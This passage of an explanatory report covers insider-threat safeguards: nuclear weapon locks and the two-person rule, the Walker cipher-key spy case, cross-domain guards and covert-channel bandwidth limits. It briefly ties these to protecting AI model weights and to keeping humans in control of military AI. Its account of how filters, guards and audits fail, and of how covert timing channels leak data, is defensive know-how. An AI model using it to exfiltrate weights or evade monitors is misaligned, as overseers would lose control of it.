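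Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take that lock, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Crews would store the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a small battlefield missile, was too difficult to include at first.

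Wiesner also pointed out that commanders could choose who held the code. If they gave it to the American officer guarding the weapon, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock, and the lock would no longer restrain that officer. The lock's value against insiders therefore depends on who holds the code, which a technician cannot determine by inspecting the lock.

The military strongly opposed the locks, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a set of slides by a computer scientist who pieced the history together from unclassified sources. Officers resented the suggestion that American troops could not be trusted, and feared that a lock might keep a weapon from working in war. The same conflict between "always" and "never" delayed safer warheads. Bellovin writes that the generals accepted the locks when they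 saw that locked weapons could go closer to the front, since Soviet troops who captured one could not use it.

Installation took much longer than the order suggested. Wiesner estimated in his memo that the widest programme would be finished in August 1964. According to Bellovin, some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, and in 1981 half of the locks in service were mechanical combination locks. Later models use codes of six or 12 digits and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if a lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have a one-in-100,000 chance of opening it. Bellovin found that people could bypass the early locks with difficulty, but he saw no sign that anyone could bypass the newest. This is weak evidence that the newest locks are secure, because he had no security clearance and the designs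 are secret.

### Unauthorized launch analysis

The military uses a study called an unauthorized launch analysis to look for ways around its own safeguards. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of an earlier manual, defined an unauthorized launch as the deliberate launch or release of a nuclear missile or bomb before the execution of a war order. The definition excluded jettisoning a bomb in an emergency.

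Analysts begin once a new weapon system's design is far enough along to study. They examine the whole system, including the missile or bomb, the launch platform and the control and support equipment, for human actions that could defeat the safeguards. A surety group convened by the responsible service then uses their report to judge whether the system meets the second standard and to recommend changes to the design or procedures. The analysts update their work when the system changes. Their reports are available only to people who need them, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

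A separate analysis covers accidental launches. It usually relies on fault trees or probability estimates, which suit component failures better than deliberate acts. An unauthorized launch analysis may be qualitative or quantitative, and the description of it in the Department of Defense's 2014 manual sets no numerical ceiling. Its stated purpose is to make such a launch as unlikely as possible while recognizing that the chance can't be eliminated. A surety group may also draft rules that let a system keep operating with a known vulnerability. The military then accepts a residual risk, much as an ordinary company does, but with far larger losses at stake.

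The military does measure the opposite failure, in which a valid launch order is not carried out. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The instruction requires the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out within the time limit. For one airborne radio link to the missile silos, 99% connectivity over a year is satisfactory and less than 96% is unacceptable. Hayes objects that the calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes the order was valid.

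This imbalance exists partly because Strategic Command can send crews exercise orders as often as it likes and count how many respond correctly, but has no comparable way to sample from the officers who might one day try to launch without an order.

### Minot, Malmstrom and the eight zeros

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with 12 cruise missiles that were due for retirement. The missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. During that time, the bomber stood overnight on the runway apron without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day.

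Several groups had handled the missiles or were supposed to check them. The crews who collected the missiles from the bunker and towed them to the plane did not verify what was inside, and the flight crew member who inspected the load looked only at the missiles under the other wing, which had dummy warheads. Nobody was trying to steal or use a weapon, and nothing suggests that one came close to exploding. But the case is direct evidence about the two-person rule, because none of the many people involved noticed the mistake. They all believed that the missiles were harmless, and each group could assume that an earlier one had checked.

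In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. It first suspended 34 officers for sharing answers or failing to report the cheating. The number soon rose to 92, about half of the base's launch officers. Officers felt pressure to score 100% because their commanders used the results to decide promotions. The Air Force maintained that its missiles had remained safe.

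The tests are part of the evidence that each officer knows the job well enough to catch the other's mistakes, and the cheating made that evidence unreliable. The silence about it seems more serious to me, because the rule also requires officers to report colleagues who break it.

The third episode concerns the coded locks on Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set their launch code to eight zeros and left it there until 1977. Bellovin repeats the claim without a source. The Air Force denied it in 2014, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. No public document settles the matter. Kennedy's order applied to weapons in NATO commands, not to Minuteman missiles in the United States, so popular versions of the story are wrong to say that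 the generals defied it.

If Blair was right, the locks gave no protection against the crews, who all knew the code. An inspector could still have reported that every missile had a working lock. The only obstacles to an unauthorized launch would have been the two-person rule and the need for a second capsule.

### Why two people may not be independent

Two people, like the two strong links in a warhead, protect a weapon better than one only to the extent that they fail separately.

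The political scientist Scott Sagan made a general case against trusting redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which deals with guards at nuclear sites. He argued that extra safeguards can introduce common-cause failures, and that organisations that feel safer take greater risks, which offsets some of the protection they have added. He also argued that people do less when they think someone else will catch the problem, which fits what happened at Minot.

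Adding guards can increase the risk of betrayal. Suppose one person in 1,000 is willing to betray the organisation. The chance of at least one traitor is then about 0.2% among two guards and about 2% among 20. Adding guards helps if the harmful act needs every guard's cooperation, but it increases the risk if a single guard can pass on the patrol schedule or let someone in. The two-person rule is meant to prevent anyone from acting alone with a weapon, but an insider can still reveal some information without anyone's help.

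Two military colleagues can fail together for many reasons. One usually outranks the other, and a lieutenant may hesitate to accuse a captain of sabotage. Crews who spend long shifts together become friends and may excuse each other's shortcuts, as the officers at Malmstrom did. After hundreds of uneventful checks, both may stop looking closely. They also have the same training and receive the same messages, so a forged order that convinced one officer would probably convince the other.

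Choosing people with different loyalties could reduce some of these problems. Bellovin reports that the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined because they preferred to have people watch one another, and they divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. Three members of rival organisations are less likely to cover for each other than two friends from one squadron, though all three could still believe the same false report.

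A no-lone zone also offers little protection against the digital threats in the new fourth standard. Someone who alters software at a supplier never enters the zone, and two honest technicians could install the altered version while following every step correctly. To counter these threats, the department adds other layers, including cybersecurity testing and checks on suppliers.

### The president and human control

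None of these measures applies to the president's own decision. The Department of Defense defines unauthorized use by whether the president approved it, so an order from the president is authorized however unwise. Officers may refuse a plainly illegal order, but no rule lets them refuse a legal one. A near-worst-case guarantee based on these measures therefore has to assume that the president is not deranged, drunk or badly mistaken.

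The usual defence of this arrangement is speed. Missiles could arrive within about half an hour, and a second official who had to agree might be unreachable or dead. Bellovin notes that presidents at one time delegated authority to use nuclear weapons so that an attack on the country's leaders could not prevent retaliation. Requiring a second official to agree would reduce the danger from one person's bad decision but make it more likely that a justified order never went out.

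Recent diplomacy has dealt with a different question, whether a human makes the decision at all. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares this with the Chinese account of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, which affirmed more broadly that AI must stay under human control. At that meeting the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, though Lonergan points out that neither has any means of enforcement or verification. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of the results from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes both but does not mention nuclear decisions.

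The 2024 statement requires less than the two-person rule. A president acting alone satisfies it, even if a faulty computer produced the warning that prompted the decision.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His published remarks did not single out nuclear weapons. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

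## Classified cryptographic keys: two-person custody and the Walker case

Like a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, a military cipher is useless if the wrong person has the key. From about 1967, a US Navy communications specialist named John Walker sold the Soviet Union the keys to several of the Navy's cipher machines. After he retired, a friend kept supplying them. The Navy did not notice for 17 years. The FBI arrested Walker in 1985 because his former wife had reported him.

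### Why the key matters more than the machine

A cipher machine scrambles a message in a way that depends on its key, usually a string of random digits. Anyone with the same type of machine and the same key can unscramble the message. Since the 19th century, cryptographers have aimed for ciphers that stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about them except the key, because a navy can't hide thousands of machines for long and needs years to replace them, but it can change a key overnight.

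Boak (1981) confirms in *A History of U.S. Communications Security* that American designers assumed the enemy would get hold of the machine. The book collects his lectures for newcomers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which designs the military's ciphers. He adds that an opponent can usually exploit a cipher with no known mathematical weakness only by acquiring its keys or picking up stray signals from the equipment.

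The overall risk therefore has two parts:

P(enemy reads the traffic) ≤ P(enemy gets the key) + P(enemy breaks in without it)

A strong cipher can make the risk of someone decrypting messages without stealing the key very small. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. But if there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone steals the key, the total annual risk is at least one in 1,000, however strong the cipher is.

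NSA was also not certain that all its ciphers could withstand mathematical attack. According to Boak, only true one-time systems, which use a fresh random key as long as the message, were provably immune. The other approved ciphers had merely resisted every attack that NSA's own staff could think of, so NSA also tried to keep the designs secret as long as possible, although it expected adversaries to learn them eventually.

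### From the factory to the shredder

The Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988) describes how contractors had to protect government keys. (COMSEC means communications security.) The contractors shared an accounting system with the armed services, with central records and local custody.

NSA made many keys centrally and issued them as printed cards, lists or punched tape. Some came in packaging that made it hard to see or copy a key before it was due to be used, or that showed if anyone had opened it. Each item under the tightest accounting had its own number. A central office kept the master record, and a custodian at each site kept a register of everything the site held.

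Before issuing a key, the custodian checked the user's clearance, need for the key and storage arrangements. The user signed a receipt, could not pass the key to a colleague in another office, and had to return it to the custodian. Every six months the central office sent the custodian a list of the items the site should have. The custodian and a witness had to look at each item, explain any discrepancy, and return the signed list within ten working days.

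Each key setting stayed in force for a fixed time, called the cryptoperiod. The site then destroyed the key in front of a witness and reported the destruction. Prompt destruction matters because an enemy can record encrypted radio messages and decrypt them later if it obtains the expired key. There are exceptions, such as a system Boak mentions that aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly. Its key was worthless to an enemy one minute after it expired.

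The manual also required two-person integrity for certain keys. This resembled the two-person rule for nuclear weapons but was stricter than a no-lone zone, because both people had to take part directly in handling the key.

| Step | Ordinary control | What two-person integrity adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transport | approved courier, with a receipt for each transfer | two people accompany the key |
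| Storage | register entry and an inventory every six months | two combination locks, so that nobody can open the safe alone |
| Loading | receipt signed by the user | two people handle the key while it goes into the machine |
| Destruction | a witness and a report | two people handle the key until nothing usable is left |

The manual singles out Top Secret keys as a priority target for foreign spies, which is presumably the main reason for the extra protection. Its procedures for Top Secret keys also covered keys that a site generated and stored for later use, but not keys it generated for immediate use. Keys for nuclear command had separate rules, called "two-person control".

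An inventory of the safe can reveal that a numbered card is missing, but not that someone has photographed it and left it there. Someone who copied the weights of an AI model would also leave the original in place.

### Limiting what one stolen key exposes

Because thefts are hard to detect, cryptographers try to make each one less valuable. If a network has n stations, each sends m messages a day, and the key lasts t days, a stolen key exposes

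n × m × t messages.

In a network of 400 stations that each send five messages a day, a stolen key exposes 60,000 messages if it lasts a month and 2,000 if it lasts a day. Giving each half of the network its own key halves both figures. Short lifetimes help much less against an insider who copies every new key as it arrives. Over a year, that person exposes all 730,000 messages whether the key changes daily or monthly.

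Smaller networks also make theft less likely, since fewer people handle each key. Boak wrote that NSA was generally comfortable with 250 to 400 holders but had tolerated much larger networks, including one with 4,900 copies of the key for the KW-7, a machine the Navy used heavily. NSA had no reliable figure for the risk per holder. If that risk were one in 10,000 each year, a network of 400 would have about a 4% chance of losing its key in a year, and a network of 4,900 about a 39% chance.

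The Navy fell far short of this ideal. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999) gives an account from inside NSA, and the National Archives has released a less heavily censored copy of the relevant chapter. According to that copy, the Navy had set up only two basic networks for its enormous traffic, one for the Atlantic and one for the Pacific. NSA discovered that the KW-7 and a related machine, the KW-37, could become vulnerable to mathematical attack above a certain volume of traffic, which the Navy routinely exceeded by a factor of six. So even without a spy, the ciphers may have been less secure than intended.

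Another way to protect keys is to keep people from touching them. In remote keying, a technician loads each machine with its own long-lasting key, perhaps once a month. The network's control station then sends the working keys by radio, encrypted so that only that machine can recover them. The network therefore needs fewer couriers and safes for its keys. Boak called this the biggest conceptual advance in setting up cipher machines since the card reader. His older colleagues disagreed about whether the original purpose was to simplify deliveries or to stop cleared people from selling keys.

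The first results disappointed him. NSA had told users for 40 years never to leave a key in an unattended machine, so they erased the keys from their machines every night and reloaded them by hand in the morning. They kept the tapes and loading devices nearby, where a thief could get at them. NSA had hoped for at most one loading device for every ten machines, but the orders suggested there would be about one for every three.

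Boak also had hopes for a sealed box that would erase its secrets or raise an alarm if anyone broke in. He wrote that the aim was to make the risk of detection unacceptable to an opponent, not to build a "perfectly" secure system. Such a box can deter only a thief who has to break in.

### Guarding the machine

In 1974, NSA asked military counter-intelligence teams to find out how well units in Europe protected their cipher equipment during a large exercise. A team succeeded if it got at least 30 minutes alone with a device, which was long enough to steal it or extract its key. In a few weeks, the team working against the Army got access to dozens of ordinary radios, sometimes along with the jeeps that carried them. When the team tried to get access to voice-encryption machines, soldiers became suspicious and nearly caught its members several times. The team got substantial access to only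 one of these machines, in a motor pool during a snowstorm. The Air Force did worse, with teams succeeding at three air bases in a row before a custodian checked their credentials.

The Army's result suggests that soldiers can protect a secret machine well when they know it is secret. But Boak pointed out that a foreign government would find it much safer to pay someone who already had access. He cited the recent case of Boyce, an employee of the contractor TRW, who had reportedly sold keys and photographs of a cipher machine's circuits at least a dozen times.

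NSA had other warnings. In the late 1960s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, and NSA heard that 20 of its officers worked full time on North Americans. The National Archives copy describes a study led by Boak, before anyone at NSA had heard of John Walker. It concluded that keys were highly vulnerable and that NSA should put every effort into protecting them better.

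### How Walker did it

Walker ran communications centres and looked after cipher equipment. Johnson dates Walker's first contact with the Soviets to January 1968, while Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, says he was selling material from at least 1967. Smith, a US Navy captain, compared the case with the British reading of German naval messages in the Second World War.

Walker was responsible for destroying KW-7 keys within 72 hours of their expiry, so he could copy them without breaking into anything. He copied the cards before destroying them, and every few months he left a batch of copies at a hiding place for a Soviet agent to collect. The records would have shown that the Navy had received the keys, used them and destroyed them on time.

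To use the keys, the Soviets needed recordings of the Navy's radio traffic, which they could make themselves, and a working machine. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 aboard. The National Archives copy reports ample indirect but no direct evidence that the machine went to a research centre south of Moscow. If it did, the designers were right to be pessimistic about losing machines, and the secrecy of the keys was the main protection left.

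Walker recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend who did the same kind of work in the Navy. Whitworth kept supplying keys after Walker retired in 1976, and Walker passed them to the Soviets. Together they sold keys for at least four types of machine, including the KW-37, which carried broadcasts to the whole fleet. Walker's brother and son also stole documents. The Soviets paid Walker more than a million dollars and Whitworth about $400,000.

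The Navy's rules required it to investigate the people who handled keys, limit access to the keys, keep records of them and destroy them by a deadline. Smith believed that these procedures would have been adequate if everyone had followed them. Laura Heath, a US Army major, however, argued in a 2005 master's thesis that the system's design made it effectively impossible to detect or prevent a rogue insider (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2009, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*; thesis recommended as a primer in the blog post *masters thesis analysis of spy case*, 2005). She wrote that background checks were cursory, often late and based largely on hunches, that far too many people had access to the keys, and that audits could not have detected illicit copying "even in theory".

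In comments on a post by Schneier (2005), former Navy operators disputed parts of Heath's thesis, saying she had confused the KW-7, which handled two-way traffic, with the KW-37, which handled the fleet broadcast. The mistake doesn't affect her argument about custody, because Walker sold keys for both machines and an auditor can't tell that a card has been copied, whichever machine it fits. Stricter background checks might have removed Walker, but even perfect bookkeeping would not have revealed his copying.

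### What the Soviets learned

A month after the arrests, the head of the Navy, Admiral James Watkins, said the Navy had the problem "bounded". Then Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who had defected, told the FBI that Walker's information had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. That is more than 160 messages a day for 17 years, according to a version of Smith's essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

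Nobody has confirmed Yurchenko's figure. He also claimed that thousands of people worked on the material. In 1994 a Russian who said he had run the effort told American intelligence that he had only 25 people and that their daily output was low. The Soviets may therefore have deciphered far fewer messages than they could have.

The messages probably included ships' positions, plans and intelligence reports. Smith doubted that they had much tactical value in most cases, since many would have been months old when the Soviets read them. He thought the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned about its own technical and tactical inferiority and about planned American weapons. In wartime the consequences could have been much worse. An expert witness at Whitworth's trial testified that the losses could have tilted the strategic balance on which the country's survival depended.

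### Why nobody noticed for 17 years

There were some signs of a leak. Soviet intelligence ships kept appearing at the right place and time to watch American exercises and weapons tests. Soviet ships, submarines and aircraft improved much faster than American analysts had predicted. Richard Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, thought from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't, and sometimes wondered whether the Navy's communications were compromised, but he had no proof.

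Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines instead, both plausible explanations. Boak describes how the same problems, as well as weak codes, had given away American air raids in Vietnam. The Soviets probably also avoided acting on what they read in ways that would reveal the source.

Smith saw a parallel with Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War and repeatedly suspected that the British were reading his messages. The German naval intelligence service assured him that they were not, but it was also responsible for the ciphers. Smith suspected that NSA had a similar bias towards trusting its own systems and procedures. The NSA history partly contradicts him, since Boak's study did conclude that keys were vulnerable. But a general warning was not enough to expose Walker, and without hard evidence of a leak, it was hard to justify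 the enormous expense of replacing the Navy's cipher systems around the world. New systems might not have helped either, because Walker and Whitworth could have sold the new keys too.

The investigation that caught Walker began in November 1984, when his former wife, Barbara, contacted the FBI. She was an admitted alcoholic, and at first the FBI did nothing. Agents in Norfolk, Virginia, took her more seriously and asked NSA to interpret Walker's Navy file. NSA replied that if he was a spy, the country had a big problem. The FBI tapped his telephones. On May 19, 1985, agents followed him to a country road in Maryland and recovered a package of classified documents he had left beside a telephone pole. They arrested him at his motel early the next morning.

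### What changed afterwards

Two-person custody of keys was already in use before the Walker ring was discovered. In 1981, Boak mentioned "two-man controlled materials" as a special measure that could make up for a large number of copies. According to the National Archives copy, the Walker case led to a decision in 1988 to *emphasize* two-person control, which is consistent with extending an existing rule. However, a retired Navy cryptologist who commented on Schneier's 2005 post remembers the change as a new requirement. His unit divided everyone into two groups, one with the combination to the safe's outer lock and one with the combination to its inner lock, and had to keep someone from each group available at all times, which he called a "scheduling nightmare".

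NSA also sped up electronic keying and the replacement of older machines, and pressed the Navy to put less traffic on each network. The Navy divided its networks further. NSA's head of communications security brought back a special clearance, which required a polygraph, for people who worked with ciphers. Officials accepted most of these reforms readily but were more divided over the polygraph.

Requiring a second custodian can greatly reduce the risk that insiders will sell keys. Boak counted more than 3,000 cryptographic accounts. Suppose that each has one custodian and that one custodian in 1,000 would sell keys. About three custodians would then be willing to sell keys at any time. If every key instead required two people whose honesty was independent, only one pair in a million would be entirely corrupt, and the chance of even one such pair among 3,000 accounts would be about 0.3%.

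The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and the independence is doubtful, since Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son. Dividing the staff into two groups also gives a thief more than one possible partner, so adding staff can raise the risk, as adding guards can at a nuclear site. Two-person custody would still have made Walker's routine much harder, because he could not have copied an expired key alone and at leisure.

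Boak had already explained why nobody could reliably measure how well such rules worked. NSA's customers wanted the agency to quantify things he considered unquantifiable, like the integrity of its people and the physical security of thousands of sites. He wrote that procedural rules were easy to circumvent and that there was "no real way to determine their effectiveness". He wanted technical protection instead, such as remote keying and tamper-resistant boxes, because engineers could at least measure its effectiveness.

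## Cross-domain guards between classified and open networks

A cross-domain guard inspects and limits what passes between networks of different classification. It comes closer to the technical protection Boak wanted than a rule about who may open a safe does.

A headquarters on a Secret network needs weather forecasts from the open internet, and it must send supply orders to truck drivers and reports to allies who may not see the rest of the network. Keeping the networks completely apart would be safer than linking them, because every link can let secrets out or attacks in. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), lists satellites, aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and equipment that soldiers wear among the places where guards operate.

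A guard joins networks at different security levels, whereas a firewall usually joins networks at the same level. Adam describes a guard as opening doors that are normally closed. It lets through only a few services, such as email, messages and file transfers, and never forwards raw internet traffic.

### No read up, no write down

The classic rules for handling several levels of secrecy on one computer come from Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*. Each program and file has a security level, which consists of a classification c (such as Secret) and a set K of categories (such as nuclear or satellite information). One level dominates another when

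c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂

A program may read a file only if the program's level dominates the file's ("no read up"). It may write to a file only if the file's level dominates the program's ("no write down"). A Top Secret program without the nuclear category can't read a Secret nuclear file, because a program's level must include all of the file's categories to dominate it.

The second rule exists because of Trojan horses, which are useful programs with a hidden harmful function. A general with a Top Secret clearance can be trusted to write an unclassified email, but a Trojan horse that the general runs can read everything the general can, and without the second rule it could copy all of it into a public file.

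The security argument is a proof by induction. If a system starts in a secure state and every step preserves the rules, it never reaches an insecure state. McLean (1987) used an imaginary "System Z" to show how little this guarantees. When anyone asks for access to a file, System Z lowers every user and file to the lowest level and then grants the request. Each state obeys both rules, but every user can read every file. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids changing the level of a file in use. McLean answered that the original model doesn't forbid this, and that a system that did would be too confining.

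The rules also protect only secrecy, so they let malicious software flow upward from an open network to a secret one. They forbid all downward flow, so the headquarters could never send the truck drivers their orders. In practice, some trusted component, such as a guard, must be allowed to break the second rule after checking what it releases. The proof does not cover whether the guard releases the right things.

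### One file's trip through a guard

Suppose an officer wants to send a Word report, with a spreadsheet and a photograph embedded in it, from a Secret network to an unclassified one. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* (2021), a fact sheet about an Air Force guard, and NIST's catalogue of security controls name the main steps in such a transfer.

The guard extracts the file from the network connection that delivered it and checks that it really is a Word document and that the policy for this route allows Word documents. It then breaks the file into parts, and breaks those down further until it has simple pieces such as text, a table of numbers and a picture.

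Next, the guard rebuilds each piece in a simpler form. It might turn the photograph into a plain grid of coloured dots and save the grid as a new image. This usually destroys malicious code that depended on the exact bytes of the old file, along with hidden details such as the camera's location. The guard doesn't have to recognise the attack to remove it. John Meyer, an executive at the contractor Arcfield, explained in Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to "raise the bar" on cybersecurity* that an infected document can continue to its destination after cleaning, whereas an ordinary email system might have left it in quarantine.

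Content filters then examine the pieces for classification markings, forbidden words or values outside a permitted range. They work best on rigid formats. For example, a latitude field in a position report that accepts only a number from −90 to 90 has little room for a hidden paragraph. Free text is much harder to filter, because no list of forbidden words would reliably stop the sentence "the ships leave on Tuesday". Guards can send free-text documents to a person for review, and the Air Force's guard has a function for this.

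Before release, a controlling program confirms that every filter ran in the right order and finished without an error. If a filter crashes, the file stays where it is. Otherwise the guard sends the rebuilt report to the unclassified network and logs its actions for investigators to use if something goes wrong later.

### One-way links

When data needs to travel in only one direction, engineers can use a data diode, a link whose hardware cannot carry anything back. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Because the sensor cannot emit light, no software fault or stolen password on the receiving side can send data back through the fibre.

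A diode that points from an open network to a secret one physically enforces "no write down" on that link. On an ordinary connection, the receiving computer confirms each packet of data, and a malicious program there could delay some confirmations to spell out a message. A diode also prevents this leak because it carries no confirmations back to the open network.

As a result, the sender never learns whether the data arrived, and has to send extra copies. Suppose a link loses one packet in 10,000. A file of a million packets would arrive with about 100 gaps. If the sender transmits every packet twice, the expected number of gaps falls to

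10⁶ × (10⁻⁴)² = 0.01

provided that the link loses the two copies independently. A brief fault could swallow both copies, so it is better to space them out.

A diode does not inspect what it carries. One that points into a secret network will let malware in, though the malware can't send anything back through it. One that points out keeps attackers from entering but will carry any secret that a program sends. An organisation that needs traffic both ways can install a diode in each direction, but the pair forms a loop through which an attacker could send commands and receive answers, so security again depends mostly on the filters.

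### Raise the Bar

The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) calls past guards "deficient" in their development, deployment and use. NSA's programme to fix these problems is called Raise the Bar. The Army dates the revised strategy to November 2017, and the vendor Green Hills Software dates the first published standards to 2018. According to NSA's web page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the programme is meant to apply to all guards that protect American classified information and all guards that companies sell for export.

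Filters should be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable, design principles that a vendor's page, Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions*, abbreviates to RAIN. NIST's catalogue contains similar requirements. Its text on redundancy, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, requires more than one filter for each type of data. The filters must use different code and supporting libraries. For example, two JPEG filters could use JPEG libraries from different vendors. The filters should be arranged in a single line so that no file skips one. Parallel arrangements for one type of data create ways around the filters, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines*.

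Using different code in each filter removes one common cause of failure. If two filters share a library, a suitable flaw in it may let an attacker get the same file past both every time. Without shared code, the attacker needs a single file that deceives two unrelated programs, which is harder, though nobody can reliably say how much harder. Other common causes remain. Both filters apply the same written policy, so neither will stop "the ships leave on Tuesday" if the policy doesn't cover it. Both also depend on the operating system to keep them separate, a task that would suit a formally verified kernel.

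NSA's office oversees laboratory testing of each guard. In a full assessment, testers try every feature, even those the customer doesn't plan to use. They test again after changes and repairs, and may test the guard where it will operate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR*, an announcement about the same Air Force guard, reports that the guard's assessment took months. Guards that pass can go on a baseline list, from which agencies are supposed to choose.

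The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) also covers chains of guards. One guard might connect a Top Secret network to a Secret one, and another might connect the Secret network to an unclassified one. Together they create a path from Top Secret to unclassified that the designers of each guard may not have planned for. The policy prohibits information from flowing down through a wider range of levels than a system is approved for, unless an isolated device enforces the rules for each transfer. It also recommends considering a different model of guard at each boundary, so that one flaw does not open both.

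In January 2022 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 8, *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022). It gave NSA's office a formal role across the government. It also ordered agencies to inventory their guards, confirm that the guards had the latest patches and usable logs, and report on their progress towards Raise the Bar, including any lack of money that prevented it. These requirements suggest that the White House still expected to find old guards in use four years after the first standards.

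NSA issued version 4.1 of the requirements in July 2022. An October 2024 edition of Adam's briefing still lists that version, although it describes the requirements as updated every year. NSA distributes them through restricted government websites, so outsiders can't easily tell what has changed since. The Army's policy cites a 2023 emergency directive on reducing the risk from guards on networks that can reach the internet. The 2022 memorandum lets NSA's director issue such a directive in response to a substantial threat, which suggests something about those guards caused serious concern.

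### Leaks measured in bits per second

A guard can inspect every message and still miss information conveyed in other ways, such as by the timing of the messages. Suppose a Trojan horse on a secret network sends only harmless, approved messages, but waits one second before some and two seconds before others. An accomplice outside can read the pauses as zeros and ones. Security engineers call this a covert channel, a path that lets a program pass on information in violation of the security policy. Lampson introduced the idea in 1973. Millen (1987) pointed out that covert channels exist even in systems whose access policy seems airtight, because the error message that refuses access to a file can itself convey information.

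The fullest official treatment is by Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. One of its examples uses a table in which the operating system keeps track of open files. A secret program either fills the last free slot or leaves it empty. A program at a lower level then tries to open a file, and gets an error if the table is full. Each attempt conveys one bit, although neither program ever touches the other's files. The highest rate is roughly

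B = 1 / (T_r + T_s + 2T_c)

where T_r is the average time to read the signal, T_s the time to set it, and T_c the time the computer takes to switch between programs. With Gligor's figures of 12.1, 3.05 and 3 milliseconds, the channel carries about 47 bits per second.

In 1985 the Department of Defense adopted a standard for secure computers that became known as the Orange Book. It did not require developers to eliminate covert channels, because some arise when programs share a processor and memory, and removing them all would make the computer very slow or expensive. It classed a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because computer terminals ran at about that speed. For slower channels, it gave this guidance:

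| Maximum rate of the channel | Recommended treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 bit per second | eliminate it, or slow it to 1 bit per second where possible |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | eliminate it where possible, or be able to record its use |
| Below 0.1 bits per second | ignore it |

The measurement method resembles a near-worst-case guarantee. Developers had to find each channel's maximum rate, which Gligor takes to mean the rate with no interference, no other programs running and a perfectly coordinated sender and receiver. A real attacker would usually leak data more slowly. But the limits applied to each channel separately, so a program using ten channels at once might leak ten times as much.

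The time a leak takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the rate. At one bit per second:

- a 64-bit encryption key takes about a minute
- a message of 2,000 characters (16,000 bits) takes about four and a half hours
- a one-megabyte document (8 million bits) takes 93 days.

The limit therefore protects large files much better than small ones, so AI companies can use the same kind of limit to protect model weights, which are large files.

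Gligor criticised the Orange Book's figures for this reason and noted that no specific policy justified them. In one of his examples, a computer holds 10,000 satellite images of farm crops and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. That is far above the limit, but an attacker would need more than three minutes for each image, and in an hour could take less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considered this threat negligible. In another example, a computer generates 64-bit keys that are each in use for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second, which the Orange Book would tolerate, leaks a key in less than 11 minutes. To make the leak take as long as the key's useful life, engineers would have to keep the rate below

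64 bits ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 0.002 bits per second.

Slowing a channel down can be harder than it looks. Engineers like to add a delay to the error message, because ordinary users rarely see it. To reduce the 47-bit channel to one bit per second, they might add about two seconds to each error. If half the signals are errors, each bit then takes one second on average. But the attacker can choose a code in which errors are rare and their positions carry the message. If a success takes t₀ = 0.021 seconds and an error takes t₁ = 1.98 seconds, information theory gives the highest possible rate C as the solution of

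2^(−C·t₀) + 2^(−C·t₁) = 1

which is about 2.4 bits per second, more than double the target. Gligor preferred a method of calculation that allows for such codes.

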